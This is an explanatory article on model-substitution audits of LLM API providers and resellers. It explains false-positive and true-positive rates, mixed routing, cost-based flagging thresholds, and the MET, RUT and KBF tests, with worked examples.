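# Error rates in model-substitution audits: false accusations and missed substitutions

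## What a substitution audit decides and how it can be wrong

A model-substitution audit is a statistical test of whether an online service runs the large language model it claims to sell access to. A customer's software sends the service a request naming a model through an application programming interface (API), and the service returns text and charges for the tokens (word fragments) used. Nothing in the text proves which model wrote it, so the auditor collects responses from the service and from a source known to be genuine, and tests whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Because language models usually answer with some randomness, the auditor can wrongly accuse an honest provider or clear a dishonest one.

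### Between the user and the model

Many customers buy access to a model through an intermediary, called a gateway, router, relay or reseller, rather than from the company that developed it. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes gateways that offer the convenience of one key and one bill for many vendors' models, sometimes at a discount. Other customers have no easy way to buy directly. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 unofficial resellers through 187 academic papers that had used them, and attributed the demand to high official prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information, for its article *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants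 sold access to Claude, Anthropic's model.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) follows a request through such a service. The client sends the request with a credential that the router issued. The router checks the credential, picks a model-provider account from a pool it manages, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. It then passes the response back and records the tokens used. Encryption does not protect the client from the router, because each connection is encrypted separately and the router decrypts the request in between. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the router can rewrite the instructions, choose another model or edit the answer, and that it controls the model name returned with the response.

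Relays have a financial incentive to substitute cheaper models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists March 2026 prices for various models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5.00 per million input tokens and $25.00 per million output tokens, while Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, cost $0.05 and $0.10. At those prices, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs the relay 1.75 cents on Opus and 0.01 cents on Qwen. A relay that bills every request as Opus but sends one in ten to Qwen cuts its model costs by almost 10%.

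A suspiciously low price is weaker evidence of substitution than it looks. China's Ministry of State Security warned in June 2026 that some relays pass off low-end models as high-end ones, according to the magazine 中国新闻周刊's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026). But the same article describes an operator who shared single subscription accounts among dozens of users, which makes access to the genuine model cheap too.

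The question also arises when customers buy directly from the company hosting the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so any company can host the model and sell access to it. Few customers can host such models themselves. The smallest recommended installation of Kimi K2, for example, takes 16 high-end processors. Hosts have the same reason as relays to save on computation, but some substitutions have more ordinary causes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mentions providers that reroute requests when the advertised model is overloaded.

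### The audit and its two errors

An audit compares two endpoints, which are addresses where software can send requests. The suspect endpoint is said to serve the named model, and the reference endpoint is one the auditor trusts to serve it. For an open-weight model, the reference can be a copy the auditor runs locally; for a closed model, it is normally the developer's own API. The auditor sends a set of requests to both endpoints, measures how much the responses differ, and compares that measure with a threshold. The verdict is DIFFERENT if the measure exceeds the threshold and SAME otherwise.

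In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat the audit as a choice between two hypotheses. P is the reference's probability distribution over possible responses to a request, and Q is the suspect endpoint's. The null hypothesis is that P = Q for the kind of request being tested, and the auditor keeps it unless the evidence against it is strong enough. The alternative is that P ≠ Q.

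Strict equality is a demanding standard, since two honest deployments of one model rarely behave identically. Fang and colleagues relax it. Their null hypothesis holds as long as the suspect differs from the reference no more than the reference differs from itself, including reasonable variation from settings and hardware. *API-TAIL* (2026) also relaxes it, but uses a composite null hypothesis, which covers a set of legitimate configurations. This null holds if the named model would produce the observed responses under any one of them.

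Whichever null the auditor adopts, two conditional probabilities describe how well the audit works:

FPR = Pr(verdict is DIFFERENT | the endpoint is honest)

TPR = Pr(verdict is DIFFERENT | the endpoint substitutes)

The false-positive rate (FPR) and the true-positive rate (TPR), also called the power of the test, together determine the probability of each of the four outcomes.

| | Verdict DIFFERENT | Verdict SAME |
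|---|---|---|
| **Endpoint is honest** | False accusation: FPR | Correct pass: 1 − FPR |
| **Endpoint substitutes** | Correct detection: TPR | Missed substitution: 1 − TPR |

Each row adds up to 1, but a low FPR does not show whether the TPR is high or low. An audit that never flags anyone, for example, has an FPR of 0 and a TPR of 0. The TPR also varies with the conditions of the audit. A crude substitute is easier to catch than a close relative of the named model, so a reported TPR means little without the substitute used, the share of requests it answers, and the number of requests in the audit.

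Suppose an auditor has 100 factual questions and the reference model's recorded answer to each. When the auditor asks the reference model again, its answer differs from the recorded one 5% of the time. The suspect endpoint's answers differ on 10 of the 100 questions, while an endpoint serving the reference model would average 5.

The p-value is the probability that an honest endpoint would produce a result at least this extreme. If the answers are independent, the binomial distribution gives a 2.8% chance of 10 or more departures. The calculation assumes that the endpoint is honest, so 2.8% is not the probability that it is honest. Calculating that probability would require knowing how common dishonest endpoints are.

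The nominal level, α, is the p-value below which the auditor has decided in advance to flag. The usual choice is 5%. Nine departures have a p-value of 6.3%, so at that level the auditor flags only at ten or more. Because departures come in whole numbers, the real FPR of this rule is 2.8% rather than 5%. The real FPR can also be higher than α. If an honest relay's settings differ slightly from the reference's, but enough to raise its departure rate from 5% to 8%, the same rule flags it 28% of the time, and the auditor has no warning that the error rate is above 5%.

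A substitute that departs on 20% of the questions triggers the rule 99.8% of the time. If it departs on only 8%, the audit misses it 72% of the time.

SAME is therefore a much weaker verdict than it sounds. An endpoint with nine departures passes, although nine is nearly twice what an honest endpoint would average. Fang and colleagues define SAME to mean that the audit did not find enough discrepancies to exceed the reference's own noise. More requests would help with that problem, but not if the provider recognises the auditor's requests and sends only those to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. The audit would then accurately measure a service that ordinary customers do not get. More requests also would not help if the provider changed models the day after the audit.

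### Three meanings of "different"

A verdict of DIFFERENT needs just as much care, because it could mean that the weights differ, that the distribution of outputs differs, or that the service is not what the seller advertised. An audit of responses tests only the distribution of outputs. Customers mostly care whether they got what they were promised, and the word "substitution" suggests a change of weights.

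*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) divides a seller's claim into five parts: the model family, the version, the numerical precision of the weights, the settings for generating and serving text, and the behaviour of the API, such as the format in which the model calls external tools. An auditor may find that responses are inconsistent with the claim as a whole, but cannot tell from text alone which part changed or whether the change was deliberate.

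The three questions can have different answers under two common practices. The first is quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, for example in 8 bits each instead of 16, to save memory and computation. The second is a hidden system prompt, instructions the provider places ahead of the customer's request without saying so.

| | Same weights? | Same output distribution? | Service as advertised? |
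|---|---|---|---|
| **Quantization** | No, a rounded version of them | Not exactly, though the shift can be slight | Depends on what the seller said about precision |
| **Hidden system prompt** | Yes | Often not | Depends on whether the customer bought the bare model |

Quantization changes a model's weights but may barely affect its output. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of four full-precision models from the text of their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. Tests that compare whole distributions can do better, but part of the practical difficulty is deciding what counts as a substitution. Cai and colleagues list 8-bit versions among the substitutes that an audit should catch. *API-TAIL* counts endpoints as honest if they advertise 8-bit weights or state no precision. If an endpoint serves 8-bit weights without disclosing it, flagging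 it is a correct detection by the first standard and a false accusation by the second. The two papers' error rates therefore measure different things, and collecting more data would not reconcile them.

A hidden system prompt creates the opposite problem. It changes the wording of the answers but not the weights, and *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests on text can then lead to a false accusation against a provider that serves the model it named. Whether the customer has a grievance depends on what they bought. Someone who paid for the bare model may well object to undisclosed instructions, while someone who bought a customer-service assistant presumably expected them. Wu and colleagues, in their study of relays, do not treat a difference from the official API as a breach of terms in itself, because a disclosed wrapper or fallback model may be part of the purchase.

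A provider can also run the genuine model but degrade the service, for example by cutting the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect this happened at some of the endpoints they examined. An audit that looked only for another model's fingerprint would pass such an endpoint.

The auditor therefore has to define "honest". The workable definition is that an honest endpoint serves the named model on every request, under any legitimate settings. The auditor has to specify which settings are legitimate before collecting data, and the FPR depends on that list.

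### Full substitution and mixed routing

A dishonest provider does not have to replace the model on every request. In full substitution it does. In mixed routing it sends some requests to the named model and the rest to a substitute. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe both with one formula, which in the notation used here reads

Q = (1 − π)P + πR

P and Q are the response probabilities of the reference and the suspect endpoint, as before, and R holds those of the substitute. The substitution rate π is the fraction of requests that the substitute answers. An honest endpoint has π = 0, full substitution has π = 1, and mixed routing has π between 0 and 1. Other papers write ε or ρ for π. Cai and colleagues give the fraction of requests that the genuine model answers, so their 0.8 corresponds to π = 0.2.

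Subtracting P from both sides gives Q − P = π(R − P). For any feature of the responses the auditor measures, mixed routing therefore multiplies the difference in probability from the reference by π. In the invented audit above, the reference departed from its recorded answers on 5% of questions and the substitute on 20%. With π = 0.2, the endpoint's overall departure rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%, and the power falls from 99.8% to 28%. The honest relay with slightly unusual settings also has a departure rate of 8%, so an auditor who only counts departures cannot distinguish the two endpoints. The audit flags each of them 28% of the time, which is a false-positive rate for the honest relay and a true-positive rate for the endpoint with mixed routing.

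The formula assumes that the provider decides at random, with a fixed probability, whether to substitute the model on each request. Real routing may depend on the question, the customer's account, the time of day or the load on the servers. The fraction of substituted requests in the auditor's traffic may then differ from the fraction in other customers' traffic.

### What the auditor can see

How well an audit can separate P from Q depends on the information available. The most widely available kind is the returned text, and Zhang, Zhang and Qin use text alone for both P and Q. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it chose and sometimes to other likely tokens. These carry far more information per request, because the auditor can read a probability directly instead of estimating it from many repeated samples. When Cai and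 colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens, Together.ai for a single token, and Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock for none.

An auditor gets the most information from a local copy of the named model's weights, which serves as the reference. With the weights, the auditor can generate as many genuine responses as the hardware allows, under any settings, and can compute the probability of each of the suspect's responses under the named model. *API-TAIL* works this way, so it needs only text from the suspect endpoint. If the named model is closed, only its developer can use this method.

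Unlike local weights, log-probabilities from the suspect endpoint come from the provider being audited. A provider that detects an audit can therefore return the genuine model's text and log-probabilities.

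## Why false accusations are usually treated as the worse error

An auditor can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In the invented audit of 100 questions, the auditor flagged an endpoint at ten or more departures, for a false-positive rate of 2.8%. Raising the threshold to twelve would cut that rate to 0.4%. The audit would still have a 98.7% chance of catching the full substitute, which departs on 20% of the questions. But its chance of catching the endpoint that sends a fifth of its requests to that substitute would drop from 28% to 10%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad each error is, and most researchers who design these audits think a false accusation is worse.

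### How audits build in the priority

Fang and colleagues call the FPR "the primary safety metric" because falsely accusing an honest provider is damaging. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing providers through verifiable computation, requires audits to detect deviations "without falsely flagging honest servers". *API-TAIL* compares audits on power only if they keep their false-alarm rate at or below 10% for every honest endpoint in the evaluation. Classical hypothesis testing follows the same order, fixing α first and then maximizing power.

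The order also appears in audits of token billing. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) tests whether a provider overstates the number of tokens it bills for. The auditor starts a score at 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λE after each response, where E is the reported number of tokens minus an estimate of the number the model would normally use for that text, and λ is a weight the auditor chooses. The auditor flags the provider once the score passes 1/α, which is 20 for an α of 5%.

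Suppose a provider pads every response by two tokens, and ignore random variation. With a weight of 0.05 the score passes 20 after 32 responses, and with a weight of 0.1 it takes only 17. But a larger weight also makes it easier for a truthful provider to cross the line by bad luck. The method's two guarantees are unequal: a truthful provider's chance of a flag stays below α, while an untruthful one can only count on being caught eventually. (In the experiments, "eventually" meant within about 70 responses.)

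The reason for this order is partly practical. An auditor with a trusted reference can collect honest responses and count how often the test flags them. The TPR depends on the substitute and the substitution rate, which the auditor doesn't know. The auditor can therefore more easily promise a limit on false accusations, although unfamiliar but legitimate settings make even that limit hard to guarantee.

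### Who pays for each error

A falsely accused provider loses customers and reputation, and it may struggle to clear its name because it cannot prove from text alone which model it ran. The customers who leave may end up with a worse service. The auditor loses credibility, which makes its later correct accusations easier to dismiss.

Researchers who relied on the endpoint also pay for a false accusation if they repeat their experiments, and they gain only reassurance. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues estimate that repeating one paper's experiments costs $50 to $500 in API fees and about $2,000 of a researcher's time. In their illustrative scenario, the experiments in 30% of the 187 papers that used unofficial resellers need repeating, for a total of $115,000 to $140,000.

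The public is also likely to hear a stronger claim than the test supports. Wang and colleagues warn that a rejection at the 5% level is "not proof of model substitution or provider misconduct", because the way a provider configures its service can also change behaviour. They advise auditors to check the documented configuration and look for corroborating evidence. For example, auditors can compare the number of prompt tokens the provider reports with their own count. If the provider's number is consistently higher, that suggests a hidden system prompt.

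Some real faults are also accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that stopped the model from choosing its most likely tokens. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, and users who wrote in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters back. An audit would have been right to flag the service, but an accusation of fraud would have been unjust.

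Missed substitutions are also easier to put right, because the auditor can repeat the audit and catch many of them later. Fang and colleagues' audit of an endpoint claiming to serve Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.24, once they had prepared the questions. Suppose an auditor repeats the invented audit every month, with the original threshold of ten and independent results. The chance of flagging the endpoint with mixed routing at least once in six months is 86%, even though each audit catches it only 28% of the time. But repeating the audit also produces more false accusations, and retracting one may not undo the damage. An honest endpoint has a 16% chance of being flagged at least once over the same six months.

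Still, customers can lose a lot during the delay. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from medical licensing exams. It answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through three resellers. The resellers' responses still matched the fingerprint of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the drop may not have come from a change of weights, but the cause would matter little to someone using the service for medical questions.

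Missed substitutions can lead safety researchers to understate or overstate a model's risk. The same study measured how harmful the models' answers were after jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. On one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a researcher using a reseller would have understated the risk. On another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 officially and 0.04 through one reseller, so a researcher using that reseller would have overstated it. Missed substitutions also hurt honest providers, who have to compete on price with rivals running cheaper models.

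The harm from a miss also depends on the substitute. Fang and colleagues exclude switches to a model in a more expensive tier from their main detection figures, on the grounds that relay operators have little reason to make them. A customer may not mind getting a better model than the one they paid for, but a researcher should, because they would attribute their results to the wrong model.

### When a flag is worth raising

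These costs can be combined in a simple rule. Let p be the probability, given the audit's results, that the endpoint substitutes. Let F be the cost of accusing an honest endpoint and M the cost of passing one that substitutes, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. A flag is wrong with probability 1 − p, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Passing has an expected cost of pM. The auditor should flag when passing would cost more:

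[p / (1 − p)] × M > F

The auditor should flag a substitution when the odds that it occurred, multiplied by the harm of a miss, exceed the harm of a false accusation. The probability of substitution must therefore be above 90% if a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, but only above 20% if a miss is four times as bad as a false accusation.

The auditor needs Bayes' rule to calculate p, the probability that the endpoint is substituting given the result, because the p-value is a different quantity. The rule multiplies the odds of substitution before the audit by the ratio of the result's probability under substitution to its probability under honesty. Suppose one endpoint in ten substitutes, and each of those sends a fifth of its requests to the substitute from the invented audit. Exactly ten departures are then about 6.1 times as likely from a substituting endpoint as from an honest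 one. The odds before the audit were 1 to 9, so afterwards they are 0.68 to 1, and p is about 40%. The result is significant at the 5% level, but the endpoint is still more likely to be honest. Flagging it makes sense only if a miss is at least 1.5 times as bad as a false accusation.

An auditor can use the same reasoning to choose a threshold in advance. If b is the base rate, the fraction of endpoints that substitute, the expected cost per audit is

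(1 − b) × FPR × F + b × (1 − TPR) × M

With b still at 10%, raising the threshold from ten departures to twelve prevents about 2.2 false accusations per 100 endpoints and adds about 1.8 misses. Even an auditor who considers the two errors equally bad should therefore prefer twelve, because honest endpoints are so much more common. If half of the endpoints substitute, the same change prevents 1.2 false accusations and adds 8.8 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a false accusation is more than seven times as bad as a miss.

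Some audits choose a threshold without saying how bad they consider each error, but the threshold still implies a judgment about this. When Fang and colleagues tested ZeroPrint, a rival method that compares how responses change when a prompt is reworded, they set its threshold at the Youden-optimal point, where TPR minus FPR is highest. That point minimises expected loss only when bM equals (1 − b)F. At a base rate of 10%, this means treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false accusation, which is roughly the opposite of the priority Fang and colleagues state for audits.

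### How often a flag is right

The base rate also affects what share of an audit's flags are correct. Suppose an auditor tests 100 endpoints, 10 of which substitute models. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the audit flags an average of 9 of the 10 substituting endpoints and 4.5 of the 90 honest ones, so 67% of its flags are correct. The table repeats the calculation for an FPR of 1%, and for a market in which 2 of the 100 endpoints substitute. The last column applies the expected-cost rule to a flagged endpoint when the auditor knows nothing else about it.

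| Endpoints that substitute | FPR | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Flag if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 5% | 9 | 4.5 | 67% | 0.5 false accusations |
| 10 of 100 | 1% | 9 | 0.9 | 91% | 0.1 false accusations |
| 2 of 100 | 5% | 1.8 | 4.9 | 27% | 2.7 false accusations |
| 2 of 100 | 1% | 1.8 | 0.98 | 65% | 0.54 false accusations |

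When substitution is rare, most of the flags from a test with a 5% FPR are false, and raising the TPR helps much less than lowering the FPR. If 10 out of 100 endpoints are substituting and the FPR is 5%, raising the TPR from 90% to 100% increases the share of correct flags only from 67% to 69%. Keeping the TPR at 90% and cutting the FPR to 1% increases it to 91%. With 2 substituting endpoints, the FPR would have to be about 0.1% for 95% of flags to be correct. This is probably the best argument for prioritizing a low FPR, and it holds even if a false accusation is no worse than a miss. It assumes that the auditor can lower the FPR without lowering the TPR, which usually means sending more requests.

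The argument weakens if substitution is common. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that 11 of the 24 reseller endpoints they tested failed a fingerprint check. Some of those flags may be wrong, and the endpoints came from only three resellers. But if 45 of every 100 endpoints really did substitute another model, 94% of flags would be correct at a 5% FPR and a 90% TPR. An auditor investigating the cheapest relays might reasonably accept a higher FPR than one checking established hosts.

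### The case for tolerating false alarms

A strict limit on the FPR can make an audit almost as useless as one that never flags anyone. *API-TAIL* recalibrated two earlier tests, including Gao and colleagues', to tolerate a wide range of legitimate settings. Judged by false alarms alone, both tests would look excellent, since neither flagged any honest endpoint in more than 0.5% of audits in the main comparison. But when the provider sent 10% of requests to a substitute, their measured power with 200 requests was zero.

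Making an audit stricter may also add false accusations without catching more substitutes. Fang and colleagues tried replacing their usual threshold with a fixed margin above the rate at which the reference disagrees with itself. With a margin of 1 percentage point, the audit flagged 2 of 16 honest retests and caught all 155 substitutes. With margins of 4 to 6 points, it flagged no honest retests and still caught every substitute, so there was no need to decide which error was worse. At 10 points, it still flagged no honest retests, but detection fell to 93.5%. The test covered only full substitutions, and 16 retests are too few to reveal small differences in the false positive rate.

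The auditor can also reduce both errors by sending more requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin set separate targets for the false-positive rate and the miss rate, then calculate how many requests are needed to meet both. Ranking the errors matters mainly when the budget is too small for that many requests, or when the substitute is too similar to the named model.

The most convincing objection, I.e. the one that changes what an auditor should actually do, is that a flag need not be an accusation.

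 Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers put a reseller's endpoint through four checks before using it:

- a fingerprint test with at least 24 queries
- Gao and colleagues' test at the 5% level
- three or more sessions on a benchmark, to look for unstable accuracy or response times
- a check of the company's legal registration

Failing any one of these tests is enough reason to avoid an endpoint. If the first three each had a false positive rate of 5% and erred independently, an honest endpoint would fail at least one of them about 14% of the time. A single failure would therefore be a poor basis for a public accusation, but a researcher choosing where to run an experiment loses little by using another endpoint.

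The same authors were much more careful when other people's reputations were at stake. They withheld the 187 papers' titles and authors, and framed their notices to the affected researchers as alerts about provenance, not allegations of misconduct.

A private flag can also lead to a second test. Suppose the auditor retests every flagged endpoint, again with a 5% FPR and a 90% TPR, and accuses only those that fail twice. If the errors are independent, the combined FPR is 0.25% and the combined TPR is 81%. With 10 substituting endpoints in 100, about 97% of the accusations would be correct, up from 67%. But the errors are often not independent. A hidden system prompt that caused the first false flag will probably cause a second. The retest should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as Wang and colleagues' token counts.

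### Which error to put first

Someone privately choosing an endpoint can reasonably treat missed substitutions as the worse error, especially if the work involves medical questions or safety measurements and the official API is available as an alternative. A false alarm then means some extra expense and inconvenience for the user, and the provider loses a customer, which harms it much less than a public accusation of fraud would. A false positive rate of 5% or even 10% may be acceptable here.

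Routine monitoring requires more caution because each repeated test is another chance for a false alarm. The auditor can still use a sensitive first test if a flag only triggers a retest and the strict limit applies to the final verdict. A customer who also has an estimate of the substitution rate can do more than stay or leave. Zhang, Zhang and Qin suggest that a customer might tolerate, price or contest a given fraction of substituted requests. Only contesting it requires evidence strong enough to support an accusation.

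Auditors are justified in prioritizing a low false-positive rate when they may name a provider publicly, withhold payment or report it to a regulator. They should set the limit according to how common substitution is, since 5% is too high where it is rare. They should also rule out innocent explanations before alleging intent. Fang and colleagues, who had no independent evidence of why the relays they flagged differed from the reference, published their results without naming the platforms.

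## Turning responses into a verdict

An auditor who wants a false-positive rate of 5% still has to find the threshold that produces it. This requires the null distribution, which is how often the test gives each possible result for an honest endpoint. The distribution was easy to find in the invented audit of 100 questions, where the reference departed from its recorded answers exactly 5% of the time by assumption. A real auditor has to estimate that rate from samples, and a bad estimate changes the false-positive rate without any visible sign.

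Three published tests use different methods to determine what results to expect from an honest endpoint. Model Equality Testing (MET), from Gao and colleagues, builds the null distribution from the audit's own responses by shuffling the record of which endpoint each one came from. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces RUT, which converts each response into a rank and uses probability theory to determine how an honest endpoint's ranks should be distributed. Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (KBF), from Fang and colleagues, counts how often the reference contradicts itself and adds a safety margin.

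### MET: shuffling the labels

MET asks whether responses from the two endpoints resemble each other as much as responses from a single endpoint do. The auditor collects several responses to each prompt from both endpoints, then scores the similarity of every pair of responses to the same prompt. Statisticians call the scoring function a kernel. The test statistic estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

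MMD = (average similarity within the reference's responses) + (average similarity within the suspect's responses) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both endpoints have the same output distribution, the three averages differ only by chance and the statistic is close to zero. If the distributions differ in a way the kernel can detect, responses from the same endpoint are on average more alike than responses from different endpoints, and the statistic is positive.

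Gao and colleagues recommend the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two responses have the same token, or the same character if the API returns plain text. A stricter kernel would count only identical responses, but long responses are almost never identical, so a small audit would find no matches. The Hamming MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. If one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, each position is "yes" half the time for both. The Hamming MMD is then zero, although the two models never give the same answer. Real substitutes rarely differ only in this way. In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the Hamming kernel generally needed the fewest samples of the kernels tested, though it was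 poor at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

To see where the threshold comes from, suppose an auditor asks each endpoint four times to name a colour. The reference answers red three times and blue once, and the suspect answers blue three times and red once. A pair of answers scores 1 if the colours match and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.5 for pairs within each set and 0.375 for pairs between the sets, so the MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

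To see whether 0.25 is large, the auditor pools the eight answers and divides them again into two groups of four, ignoring where they came from. There are 70 ways to do this, and 34 of them give an MMD of 0.25 or more. The p-value is 34/70, or 49%, so the result is unremarkable. If all four reference answers had been red and all four suspect answers blue, the MMD would have been 2. Only 2 of the 70 divisions would give an MMD that large, for a p-value of 2.9%.

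This procedure is a permutation test. Under the null hypothesis, both endpoints draw from the same distribution, so the responses are exchangeable. Their labels then carry no information, and all 70 divisions were equally likely to be the real one. The real division therefore lands among the most extreme 5% at most 5% of the time, and the auditor needs no theory of how language models write to rely on this. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) points out that this guarantee holds at any sample size, whereas the alternative, a formula for the distribution of the MMD in very large samples, is only approximate in small ones.

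With 250 responses per endpoint, as in most of Gao and colleagues' simulations, there are far too many divisions to list, so a computer draws some at random. This introduces a small trap. If b of the m random shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the obvious p-value is b/m. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this is slightly too small, and that the auditor should use

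p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The extra 1 counts the real labelling, which is one of the equally likely arrangements. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that adding the unshuffled data to the set of shuffles has the same effect.

The correction hardly matters for a single audit. An auditor who computes b/m and flags at 5% or below has a real FPR of 5.9% with 100 shuffles and 5.1% with 1,000. The correction matters much more when an auditor tests many endpoints and uses a stricter level for each. Suppose 31 endpoints are all honest, and the auditor wants at most a 5% chance of accusing any of them. Dividing 5% by 31 gives a level of 0.16% per endpoint. With 100 shuffles, though, b is zero for about 1% of honest endpoints, and b/m then gives a p-value of zero, which is below any level. The chance of at least one false accusation is therefore about 27%. The corrected formula cannot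 go below 1/101 with 100 shuffles, so the auditor needs at least 619 shuffles to flag any endpoint at the 0.16% level.

An auditor who can sample the reference cheaply can instead simulate honest audits. The auditor draws both sets of responses from the reference, computes the MMD, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and compares the observed MMD with the simulated ones. Gao and colleagues used this method for their main experiments, drawing on as many as 15,000 stored responses per prompt, and found that shuffling had similar power. When they tested eight full-precision models against themselves, the simulated threshold produced false positives in 4% to 7% of audits, close to the nominal 5%. Shuffling is the practical choice for a closed model, where the auditor pays for every reference response.

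Both methods test for strict equality, which honest hosts may fail. Gao and colleagues allow for one common variation, numerical precision, by testing the endpoint against both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the model. They flag it only if both tests reject. If the endpoint matches either version, the chance that both tests reject cannot exceed the chance that the matching one does, so the FPR stays below α, though the rule loses some power. *API-TAIL* extends this idea by simulating many honest configurations and using the largest of their 95th percentiles as its threshold.

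### RUT: ranking one response among a hundred

MET needs several responses to each prompt, which costs money and makes the traffic look odd. RUT sends each prompt to the suspect endpoint only once, and the auditor runs the same prompt 100 times on a local copy of the model. The standard audit uses 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, so the auditor pays for 100 API responses and generates 10,000 locally. RUT works only for open-weight models.

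The auditor scores each response by how improbable its text is under the reference model. At every position, the reference model ranks all the tokens in its vocabulary from most to least probable. The auditor takes the logarithm of the rank of the token that actually appears, then averages these logarithms over the response. A response that always uses the top-ranked token scores 0. A five-token response whose tokens rank 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2 scores (ln 3 + ln 2) / 5, or 0.36. Zhu and colleagues tried five scores, including log-probability, and found that this one best separated models from their altered versions.

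The auditor then places the suspect's score among the 100 local scores for the same prompt:

r = (number of lower local scores + U × number of tied local scores) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1. If 62 local scores are lower, 8 are tied and U is 0.5, then r is 0.66. Ties are common because a model at a low temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens) often repeats itself word for word. Without the random number, the tied ranks would cluster at a few values, and an endpoint serving the claimed model would look suspicious.

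If the suspect endpoint serves the reference model, its response is one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. Over many prompts, r should therefore be spread approximately evenly between 0 and 1. The exact version counts the suspect's own response among the ties and divides by 101, for the same reason that Phipson and Smyth add 1 to the numerator and denominator of their fraction. With 100 local responses, the difference is slight.

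The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread. The auditor sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest, writes r₍ᵢ₎ for the one in position i, and computes

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

The fraction (2i − 1)/(2n) is where the i-th rank would fall if the ranks were evenly spaced. With 100 prompts, these positions are 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. At the 5% level, the threshold for ω² is about 0.46. Suppose a substitute's text is a little too surprising, so that its ranks are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. Then ω² is about 1.3, and the auditor flags the endpoint.

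The threshold of 0.46 is the same for every model and set of prompts. An auditor using RUT does not need to shuffle anything or measure the reference's noise separately, because comparing each response with local responses to the same prompt already accounts for that noise.

A dishonest endpoint can also produce the even spread that is guaranteed for an honest one. A substitute that writes different text with the same distribution of scores would pass. A substitute whose text is too surprising on half the prompts and too predictable on the other half might also pass, because the test pools the ranks from all prompts. Like the Hamming kernel's blind spot, this limits the test's power but doesn't affect its FPR.

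### KBF: counting mismatches against a noisy reference

KBF needs only text output, so it works for closed models. It counts how often the suspect's numerical answers to factual questions differ from the reference's earlier answers. Most models agree on common facts, and the reference's own answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. KBF therefore uses questions between these extremes, which the reference answers consistently and other models often answer differently. The reference's answers don't have to be right, so even a wrong boiling point works as a fingerprint if the reference gives it every time.

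To find such questions, the auditor has the reference propose facts in 15 fields, such as chemistry, astronomy and programming. The reference then answers each resulting question once at temperature 0 and twice at temperature 0.7. The auditor keeps a question only if the three answers agree within a tolerance, such as 3°C for a boiling point, and can also discard questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way.

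Some questions pass the screening by luck, so agreement at this stage overstates how stable the answers are. The auditor therefore asks the reference all the surviving questions again and measures how often the new answers disagree with the stored ones. This self-disagreement rate estimates the mismatch rate of an honest endpoint. For GPT-5.4, Fang and colleagues retained 317 questions and measured a rate of 1.6% (5 mismatches).

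The 1.6% figure is only an estimate of the true rate, since a single retest could easily have produced 2 mismatches or 9. If the true rate were exactly 5 in 317 and the auditor always used the observed rate to set the threshold for a 5% test, unlucky calibrations would raise the real FPR to between 11% and 12%. Most of the increase would come from retests with three or fewer mismatches, which make the reference look more stable than it is and lead to a threshold that is too low.

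KBF deals with this by using a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which answers the question of how high the true rate could plausibly be given the retest. The bound, p₀, is the rate at which 5 or fewer mismatches in 317 answers would have only a 1% chance of occurring:

Pr(X ≤ 5) = 0.01, where X ~ Binomial(317, p₀)

The solution is p₀ = 4.08%, about two and a half times the observed rate. At p₀, the retest would have produced 13 mismatches on average. A bound computed this way falls below the true rate in at most 1% of calibrations, whatever the true rate is.

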